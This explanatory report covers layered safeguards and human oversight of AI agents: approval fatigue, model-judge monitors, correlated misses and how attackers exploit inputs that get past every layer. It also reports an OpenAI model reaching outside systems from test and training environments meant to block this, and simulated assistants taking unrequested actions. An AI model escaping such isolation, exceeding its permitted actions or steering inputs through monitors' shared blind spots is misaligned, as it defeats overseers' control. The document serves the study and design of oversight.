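People are also bad at finding rare things. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants checked whether pairs of faces showed the same person. They missed 25 per cent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. The invoice company's bad invoices would be far rarer, at 20 in 10,000.

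This effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results.

Planting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 extra displays and told them after each one whether it had contained a T. False alarms stayed at about 2 per cent or below. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted that kind.

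Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. The invoice company could plant forged invoices, which would also show how many its clerks miss. But clerks who practised on forged bank details might get no better at noticing inflated amounts.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers who supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had warned the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions, but the programmers found and fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed little. The time they took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes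 when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

The programmers fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that seeing the agent fail improves vigilance very briefly, though the second figure comes from only six people.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask permission to run commands or change files so often that users may start approving requests without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

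Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

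The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the fall over the session is consistent with fatigue.

Many approval prompts also contain too little information for a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but it doesn't show what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

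Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group approved every action, a second decided only on actions a model referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance.

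| Method | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Decide cases referred by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules did badly mainly because 81 per cent of them required the assistant to ask the user. When it asked, these users approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. All 31 who were asked about an unnecessary call to the airport approved it.

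People in all three groups did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they received few prompts and could understand them. The comparison is rough because most of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild, and some users may have welcomed them.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that they usually can't. An agency can still point to the human reviewer as a safeguard to justify using an algorithm that it should have repaired or rejected. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

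Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead.

The experiments on coding agents support much of this argument. If a company required a person to approve every command, and that person caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, the company would have a record of human approval for nearly everything that went wrong. But that figure comes from one way of organising the work, and researchers have measured better results with others. Those results weaken Green's claim that people can't do the job, but they don't resolve the worry about legitimacy, because even an excellent reviewer of individual decisions may have no authority to question whether the agency should use the algorithm.

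### Designs that help

Triage means sending people only the cases that need their judgement. In Anthropic's automatic mode, a language model approves or rejects each action, replacing most approval prompts to people. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and wrongly rejected 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary commands. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

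Triage can also mean limiting what the agent can damage, so that it needs permission less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer. Developers can also ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

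Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then tires. When the system referred every action to the reviewer, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires, so the simulation shows that referring fewer cases can be safer, but it doesn't show where a real team should set the limit.

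Experienced users seem to move towards a similar arrangement on their own, going from in the loop to on the loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupt them more often.

Independent judgement means that people decide before they see the AI system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. The pathologists worked this way, which may be one reason they so rarely abandoned a correct judgement. It takes longer, because people have to do the work the system was meant to save them. The invoice company might use it only for large payments and new suppliers.

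Reviewers also do better when they are shown which outputs are more likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases, three with errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit presumably depends on accurate lights, since a green light on a wrong diagnosis could make a doctor less careful.

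Surge staffing means having trained people ready to join when demand rises. Waymo has published no measurements of how well its extra agents work, but the queue example shows why they need to join quickly. If ten more people join the team of 20 as soon as requests rise to 60 a minute, no backlog forms. If they join an hour later, 1,200 requests are already waiting, and the larger team can only keep that number from growing. Clearing the backlog in another hour would take 20 extra people instead of ten if requests kept arriving at the same rate. An early alert like the one Waymo has added can therefore greatly reduce the number of extra people needed. A change that lets the system safely handle half the requests without asking would also help, since the original 20 people could answer the remaining 30 a minute.

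## How likely the layers are to fail together

A clerk who reviews a payment is usually one of several checks on it. If the company's software misses 10 per cent of bad invoices and its clerks also miss 10 per cent, about 1 per cent should get past both, provided their misses are independent. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. But if they all fail in exactly the same cases, the risk is still 10 per cent, the same as with one technique.

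Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. To find out where, an engineer has to measure how often the layers miss the same cases, because their separate miss rates don't show this.

### Correcting the multiplication

For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful cases that both miss is:

P = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the simple multiplication. The second corrects it using ρ (rho), the correlation between the two layers' misses. To calculate ρ, the company lists past bad invoices and marks each one 1 if the first layer missed it or 0 if the layer caught it. It does the same for the second layer in another column, then calculates the correlation between the two columns. If ρ is zero, the correction disappears. A positive ρ means the layers tend to miss the same invoices, and a negative ρ means each tends to catch what the other misses.

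Suppose the company receives 240 bad invoices a year and each of two layers misses 10 per cent of them:

| ρ | Missed by both | Bad invoices paid per year | Chance that the second layer misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.4 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 6.7 | 28% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 11.7 | 49% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 24 | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.43, the second layer still halves the number of bad invoices the company pays, so it may well be worth having. But a company that had budgeted for 2.4 of them a year would pay nearly five times as many.

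A low ρ can be misleading when one layer is much better than the other. If one layer misses 5 per cent of cases and the other 50 per cent, ρ can't exceed 0.23. At that value the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

### A test on 1,119 agent actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often checks on AI agents miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as commands that change files or databases. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block, 379 were legitimate, and the other 180 deserved only a warning.

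The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The other layers were four model judges, language models asked to approve or reject each action: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The older Opus 4.8 answered in place of Opus 5 in 50 of 112 batches, although Yang had not requested it. The actions stayed the same throughout, so no attacker was adapting to the checks.

The table shows the results for two pairs of layers on the 560 actions that should have been blocked.

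| | Two judges (Haiku and Opus) | Rule layer and one judge (Opus) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first | 10.5% | 13.4% |
| Missed by the second | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Missed by both, in the test | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| ρ | 0.43 | −0.02 |

The two judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and they shared 29 of those misses, compared with about six expected if their misses were independent. The rule layer missed 75 and shared seven with Opus, slightly fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. Misses were statistically significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge.

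Seven shared misses are too few for a precise estimate. Yang's confidence interval for that pair's joint miss rate runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent, so the true rate could be nearly double what multiplication predicts. A formal test of independence between the rule layer and the judges was also inconclusive. The study therefore found no sign of a correlation between them but did not rule one out. Yang also developed the rule layer, so a repeat by another team would be valuable.

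### Counting escalation as a catch

A layer in Yang's test could also send an action to a person for review. The figures above count this as a catch, but the action is caught only if the person stops it.

Whether to count actions sent for review as catches or misses matters most for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to reviewers. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if they count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they count as misses. The true rate depends on how many of them the reviewers would refuse. If the reviewers did no better than the paid testers who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, it would be about 8.7 per cent.

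Five of Yang's conclusions depended on this choice, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when escalations counted as catches. For example, it seemed less correlated with the other judges, with ρ between 0.15 and 0.25. When escalations counted as misses, ρ was always at least 0.33. A company with no reviewers, or with overloaded ones, should count escalations as misses.

### Equivalent layers

Yang also converts each result into a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers, all equally good, that would produce the joint miss rate found in the test:

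equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of cases. If 0.1 per cent of cases get past all three, the formula gives three equivalent layers. If 1 per cent do, it gives two, so the three layers give the protection of two independent ones. For Haiku and Opus, the joint rate of 5.2 per cent gives 1.32 equivalent layers.

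These are Yang's results with escalations counted as misses:

| Layers | Number of layers | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| The three Claude judges | 3 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 2 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 5 | 2.77 |

The rule layer with any one judge did better on this measure than all four judges together. All four judges missed the same 19 dangerous actions, and adding the rule layer cut the number to two. (With only two shared misses, the 2.77 is very imprecise.)

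The measure can be misleadingly high when the layers' miss rates differ widely. A layer that misses 5 per cent and one that misses 50 per cent would count as 1.62 equivalent layers even if the weaker one caught nothing the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For the rule layer with a judge, that minimum was between 1.01 and 1.09, so the high scores in the table reflect layers missing different cases.

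A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang extended the rule layer with extra patterns for cloud services, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the judges already caught almost all of the actions that the new patterns caught, and adding the patterns to a combination of a rule layer and three judges stopped no more actions. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions on its own but caught a few that three judges had missed.

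### A rule layer on outside data

The rule layer's 13.4 per cent miss rate combines very different results from three collections of actions. Yang had tuned the rules on one collection and added missing rules after testing them on another, and the rule layer missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each. The third covered cloud accounts, databases and other subjects that the rules weren't written for, and there the rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9 per cent.

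A layer that misses half of all cases is not much use as a second check, even if its errors are independent of the first layer's. If a judge misses 10.5 per cent of cases and an independent rule layer misses 52.9 per cent, 5.6 per cent get past both. That is slightly worse than the 5.2 per cent that got past two correlated judges in the main test.

The rule layer's misses may also overlap more with the judges' on harder material. Yang tested the layers on 558 risky commands collected by another team, and every layer missed most of them. On these commands, the rule layer's misses and a judge's were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The invoice company should therefore test a combination of layers on its own invoices before relying on it.

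### Hard cases

Layers can fail together even if they aren't connected, because some cases are hard for all of them. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this for programs written by separate teams.

Suppose that a fifth of bad invoices are skilful forgeries, which each of two layers misses 40 per cent of the time. Each layer misses the rest only 2.5 per cent of the time, which makes its overall miss rate 10 per cent. Suppose also that on any particular invoice, one layer's result has no influence on the other's. Both layers then miss:

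0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 3.25%

Multiplying the overall miss rates would have given 1 per cent. For two equally good layers, the joint miss rate exceeds the product by the variance of the miss rate across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, generalises this to different layers, where the difference is the covariance of their miss rates. The covariance is small, or even negative, if the cases that are hard for one layer are easy for the other.

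The best-known evidence comes from an experiment published in 1986. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program side by side and taking the majority's answer, assuming that programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

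Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. The researchers' test statistic implies that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from subtle points of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Programs from both universities shared these faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, but not that they are useless.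 They had tested versions of only one fairly small program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometrical error of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool often made no difference, as 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

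Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three failed on 131. The benefit came mainly from outvoting the few very bad programs, the worst of which failed on over 10,000 inputs. Voting couldn't correct an error that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

It is hard to tell how much of the overlap between Yang's judges comes from hard cases. Yang estimated each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the extra shared misses, depending on which layers were included and how escalations were counted. The rest could come from something the judges have in common, or from kinds of difficulty that this method doesn't measure.

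### Common models, evidence and infrastructure

A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail for the same reason. Hard cases are one such reason, and the design of the layers can add others.

Two judges built on the same base model will probably have many of the same blind spots. Using a second judge from another company helps less than one might expect, partly because different vendors often train on the same public data, as Ghanem points out. When Yang added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, pairing it with each of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

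Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

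For nine judges (k = 9), this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member.

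These examples were difficult, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of the 100 people, who sometimes disagreed among themselves. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026. A panel that votes works differently from a stack in which any layer can block, so the 2.2 votes can't be compared directly with Yang's equivalent layers. But both studies found that adding similar judges soon stops helping.

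Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. If three different models check a payment against the same forged e-mail, all three may approve it, because nothing else they have contradicts it. In tests of payment approval, Zanolini (2026, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*) found that monitors reading the same source tended to be fooled together, and recommends counting the independent sources that support a payment instead of the monitors that approve it. For the invoice company, a simple comparison with the supplier register may therefore protect better than a second model that reads the invoice.

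Layers that share infrastructure can all stop at once. Engineers describe this risk with the beta factor, which for a pair of components is the share of one's failures whose cause also disables the other. Suppose two screening services are each down 0.1 per cent of the time. If their outages were independent, both would be down at once for about 30 seconds a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime came from outages at a cloud provider they share, that would rise to about 53 minutes a year. In Cloudflare's 2025 outage, many customers lost both their protection and the login page they needed to work around the problem.

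Even checks on different computers can share a wrong definition, like the one in CrowdStrike's validator.

### Why an attacker does better than the average

The correlation between the layers' failures is an average over the cases in a test. An attacker looks for cases that get past every layer, so the average will usually understate how likely the layers are to fail together under attack.

In the example of the skilful forgeries, both layers missed 3.25 per cent of all bad invoices. If fraudsters learn to send only skilful forgeries, both layers will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of them. Neither layer has become worse, and their misses on these forgeries are independent. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one forgery gets through both layers rises from about 28 to 83 per cent.

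Seven of Yang's 560 dangerous actions got past both the rule layer and Opus. An attacker who knew one of the seven could send it repeatedly, and the average rate of 1.3 per cent would be irrelevant. Yang therefore warns against treating two equivalent layers as protection from an attack aimed at what both miss.

Layering still makes attacks harder, because the same input has to get past every check. It is difficult to predict how much harder from tests of each check alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied seven safeguards for language models and found that measuring them individually did not reliably predict how the combined stack would perform under attack.

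### False alarms accumulate

If any layer can block an invoice, each new layer adds another chance of blocking a good one. With n independent checks that each have a false alarm rate f:

share of good cases blocked = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Five checks with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent each therefore block 4.9 per cent of good cases. The company would hold up about 490 good invoices a month instead of 100, and its clerks would spend 49 hours on them instead of 10.

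Overlapping errors lower the combined false alarm rate, although they raise the combined miss rate. If each of the five checks flags 1 per cent of good invoices, together they block 1 per cent when they all flag the same ones and 5 per cent when no two flag the same one. In Yang's test, Haiku raised false alarms on 18 of the 379 legitimate actions and Opus on 16. Using both would block between 4.7 and 9.0 per cent of legitimate actions, depending on how many false alarms they share.

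The company could also block an invoice only when at least two of the five checks flag it. The table compares this with blocking on any flag, assuming each check misses 10 per cent of bad invoices. The last column uses the mixture of skilful forgeries and easier cases.

| When the company blocks | Good invoices blocked | Bad invoices missed, if all are equally hard | Bad invoices missed, if some are hard |
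|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it, with no other checks | 1.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five checks flags it | 4.9% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| At least two of five flag it | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.7% |

Requiring two flags nearly eliminates false alarms. If all bad invoices were equally hard to catch, it would also seem to add almost no misses. With a realistic mix of easy and hard cases, the company misses about 1.7 per cent of bad invoices instead of 0.2 per cent. That trade-off may still be worthwhile for duplicate invoices, but probably not for changed bank details, where one failed check against the supplier register should be enough to hold a payment.

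### When more layers make a system less safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex, and that complexity creates new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe another of Perrow's examples in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

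Examples from software include the feature limit that stopped Cloudflare's proxy and the CrowdStrike update that crashed the computers it was meant to protect.

Scott Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gives three reasons why adding guards at nuclear sites may reduce security. An added guard can create a new way for the whole system to fail, for example by secretly working with thieves. Guards may also make less effort because they expect others to do the work. Finally, managers who feel safer may take more risks.

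Clerks can illustrate the second reason. Suppose one clerk catches 80 per cent of bad invoices. The company adds a second, and each now relies on the other and catches only half. Together they catch 75 per cent, even if their misses are independent, which is less than the first clerk caught alone. Adding the second clerk helps only if each still catches more than about 55 per cent. The third reason would apply if the company responded to its new checks by letting the AI system make larger payments without approval.

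Sagan explains how extra guards can backfire, but not how often they do. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three reasons. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but the size of the simulated effect depends on the assumptions.

Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's criticism of redundancy compelling but reject the conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. They argue that redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts so that problems don't spread. For example, if the invoice agent can't send e-mail, nobody has to build, maintain and monitor a filter for its messages.

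Where the company does need a second check, the criticism applies most strongly to one that resembles the first. A fourth judge adds cost and false alarms and mostly catches what the other three already catch. A check that uses a different method can catch much more of what the others miss. Ghanem argues that fixed analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. In Yang's test, the rule layer cut the judges' shared misses from 19 to two. Calling the supplier on a number already on file also provides different evidence and adds very little complexity.

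## Who runs the layers, tests them and answers for them

If the accounts manager can skip the phone calls to the supplier in a busy week, the company loses that layer of protection even though no software has failed. The company therefore has to decide who runs each layer, who may change it and who checks that it still works.

### The three lines

Many companies divide this work into three "lines", following a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who provide a service and manage its everyday risks. In the invoice system, these are the clerks and the engineers who maintain the software. The second line is a risk team, which sets limits and challenges the first line's decisions. It might allow at most two bad invoices a month to get through, and object to any change likely to break that limit. The third line is internal audit, which examines everyone else's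 work and reports directly to the board, so a manager can't easily suppress unfavorable findings.

AI developers hire outsiders to test particular models and safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone checks the organisation as a whole. An auditor could examine the model, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions, but examining only one of these leaves a gap. Tests of the monitoring can show whether staff would notice and contain an attack, but not how often attacks succeed. A review of decision-making can find everything in order while the technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which intruders exploited.

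Staff who recently helped design a control shouldn't audit it, and outsiders may distrust an audit done entirely by employees. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Audits also go out of date. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, or about three between audits. After an incident or a sudden change, a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

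If the invoice company is too small for three departments, it can still make sure that the engineer who proposes a change isn't the person who approves it, and pay an outside accountant to check the arrangement once a year.

### Who may change a layer or stop the system

The invoice company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hold more invoices | Operating team | It informs the risk function the same day |
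| Hold fewer invoices | Risk function, at the operating team's request | Tests on past invoices show how many more bad ones would get through |
| Switch off a layer | Risk function | The layer comes back on automatically after a set time |
| Stop all payments | Any clerk or engineer on duty | A review follows, but nobody has to give permission first |
| Restart payments | Operating team and risk function together | Somebody has found the cause |

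These rules make it easier to be careful than to relax. They suit a payments department, where a day's delay does little harm. A hospital or an internet provider might need its risk function's approval for a full stop as well, because stopping can do serious harm. Even in the invoice company, a stop delays legitimate payments, so somebody should review each stop. But if the company punishes a clerk for an honest false alarm, other clerks will hesitate to stop the system.

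Suppose instead that one team runs the filter, sets its threshold and judges its performance. In the earlier suspicion-score example, raising the threshold saves about 56 hours of checking a month but lets six more bad invoices through. The team notices the saved hours immediately, while the extra bad payments may be discovered months later, perhaps in another department's budget. The threshold can gradually rise without anyone being dishonest. The team would probably test the filter on the kinds of fraud it already knows about and report a good result.

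### Planting bad cases

To measure misses, the company must know which invoices are bad, and in live traffic it usually doesn't. The risk function can plant forged invoices among the real ones without telling the clerks. Each forgery asks for payment to an account that the company itself owns, so the company loses no money if it is paid. A forgery counts as caught only if no payment goes out, so one that the software flags but a clerk releases counts as a miss for the whole arrangement.

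Suppose the risk function plants ten forgeries a month and 12 of the year's 120 get through. The estimated miss rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 17 per cent. If the company also caught 216 real bad invoices that year, it can estimate how many there were:

real bad invoices = number caught / (1 − miss rate) = 216 / 0.9 = 240

About 24 therefore got through, though the confidence interval allows for anything from about 14 to 44.

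Planted cases also show whether layers fail together. If two layers each miss 10 per cent independently, about one of the 120 forgeries should get past both. With a correlation of 0.43, which Yang found for two model judges, about six would. Independent layers would be unlikely to miss the same six by chance.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the forgeries resemble current fraud. If the risk function plants copies of last year's frauds and fraudsters have since changed their methods, the true miss rate will be higher than estimated.

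### Faults, outside testers and drills

Planted invoices test the layers while everything is working. Engineers can test what happens when something breaks by deliberately breaking parts of the system, which they call fault injection. They might cut the connection to the supplier register, deliver an empty file or delay every answer by a minute, and then check whether the system fails closed, open or stale as they expected. With five layers, there are only five single failures and ten pairs to test, so the company could try them all. It would start with a copy of the system, then use a small share of live traffic with somebody ready to undo the fault.

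A broken monitor is easy to overlook because it sends no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. To check the monitor, the company can send it a harmless test case every hour that should trigger an alert. If no alert arrives within a few minutes, the monitor isn't working.

Isolated test environments also need regular testing, by a program inside that tries to reach the internet and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Operators shouldn't assume the isolation works. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

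Outside testers are useful because they don't share the designers' assumptions. They can show that a weakness exists, but their success rate is a poor estimate of how often real attackers will succeed. Before the test, the company should agree to send the results to the board, whatever they are. Testers who only use the finished product can't examine how staff respond to alerts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, proposes that assessors work inside AI companies to examine risks that depend on internal systems and practices.

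Drills test the people, and can reveal that a clerk doesn't know she may stop payments or that the emergency password has expired. Cloudflare's practice with its backup access was a drill of this kind. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that AI developers prepare a range of responses to problems in released models, including an emergency shutdown. Developers now have such controls, and some have had to use them.

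### Detection and containment

Time to detection runs from the start of a problem to the first alert or report of it. Time to containment runs from detection until the harm stops growing. Some organisations measure both from the start of the problem, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. If a problem does harm at a steady rate:

total harm = harm per minute × (minutes to detection + minutes to containment)

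| Incident | Time to detection | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's outage, 18 November 2025 | 3 minutes | About 3 hours, with some relief after 94 minutes |
| OpenAI's training incident, 20 September 2026 | Up to 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |

The OpenAI figures come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A misconfiguration let an agent in training contact an outside chatbot from an environment meant to prevent this. The monitoring system detected the contact within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

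In both cases, detection was fast but containment was slow. OpenAI now has a central control that stops its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. If the control breaks, the most capable models also stop. With such a control, nearly all the delay in a similar incident would come from people deciding whether to use it.

The invoice company has half an hour to withdraw a payment order. If an alert arrives after ten minutes, a clerk takes five to read it and the withdrawal takes another five, the company recovers the money with ten minutes to spare. But if the clerk must first spend 15 minutes finding a manager, the order goes through. Letting the clerk stop payments without a manager saves more time than faster software could, unless the clerks are already overloaded with alerts.

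Average detection times can look better than they should because they leave out problems nobody has noticed. Planted cases also help here, since the company knows when each one started.

### Monitors need testing too

A monitor may consist of rules, a threshold, a model judge and the judge's written instructions, and changing any of them can alter what the monitor misses. The company should keep each version, with the date, author and reason for the change, and record which version judged each invoice. It can then restore the last good version after a bad change and identify the invoices that need a second check. If a vendor supplies the judge, the company should also record which model answered, because in Yang's test an older model sometimes replaced the one requested.

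Before a new version goes live, engineers can run it on a fixed set of past cases and compare it with the old version case by case. Suppose the old version caught 90 of 100 forgeries, and the new one catches 92 but misses seven that the old one caught. If those seven all involve changed bank details, the company may lose more money than before, even though the new version catches more forgeries.

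Monitors also need new tests when the main model changes. A probe depends on one model's internal numbers, so engineers have to retrain it for a new model. A filter designed around the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new model's. Engineers also tend to adjust a monitor until it does well on the fixed set of test cases, so someone else should keep part of the set hidden from them and replace the cases regularly.

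### OpenAI's published safeguards

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. For models on general release, OpenAI combines the model's own training with classifiers and later investigation, according to 日本時事新聞. Before a release, it tests the model with an automated attacker and publishes its evaluation results in a "system card". Outside testers also examine the most capable models. Staff review alerts from employees' earlier use of the model, in case its behaviour has changed.

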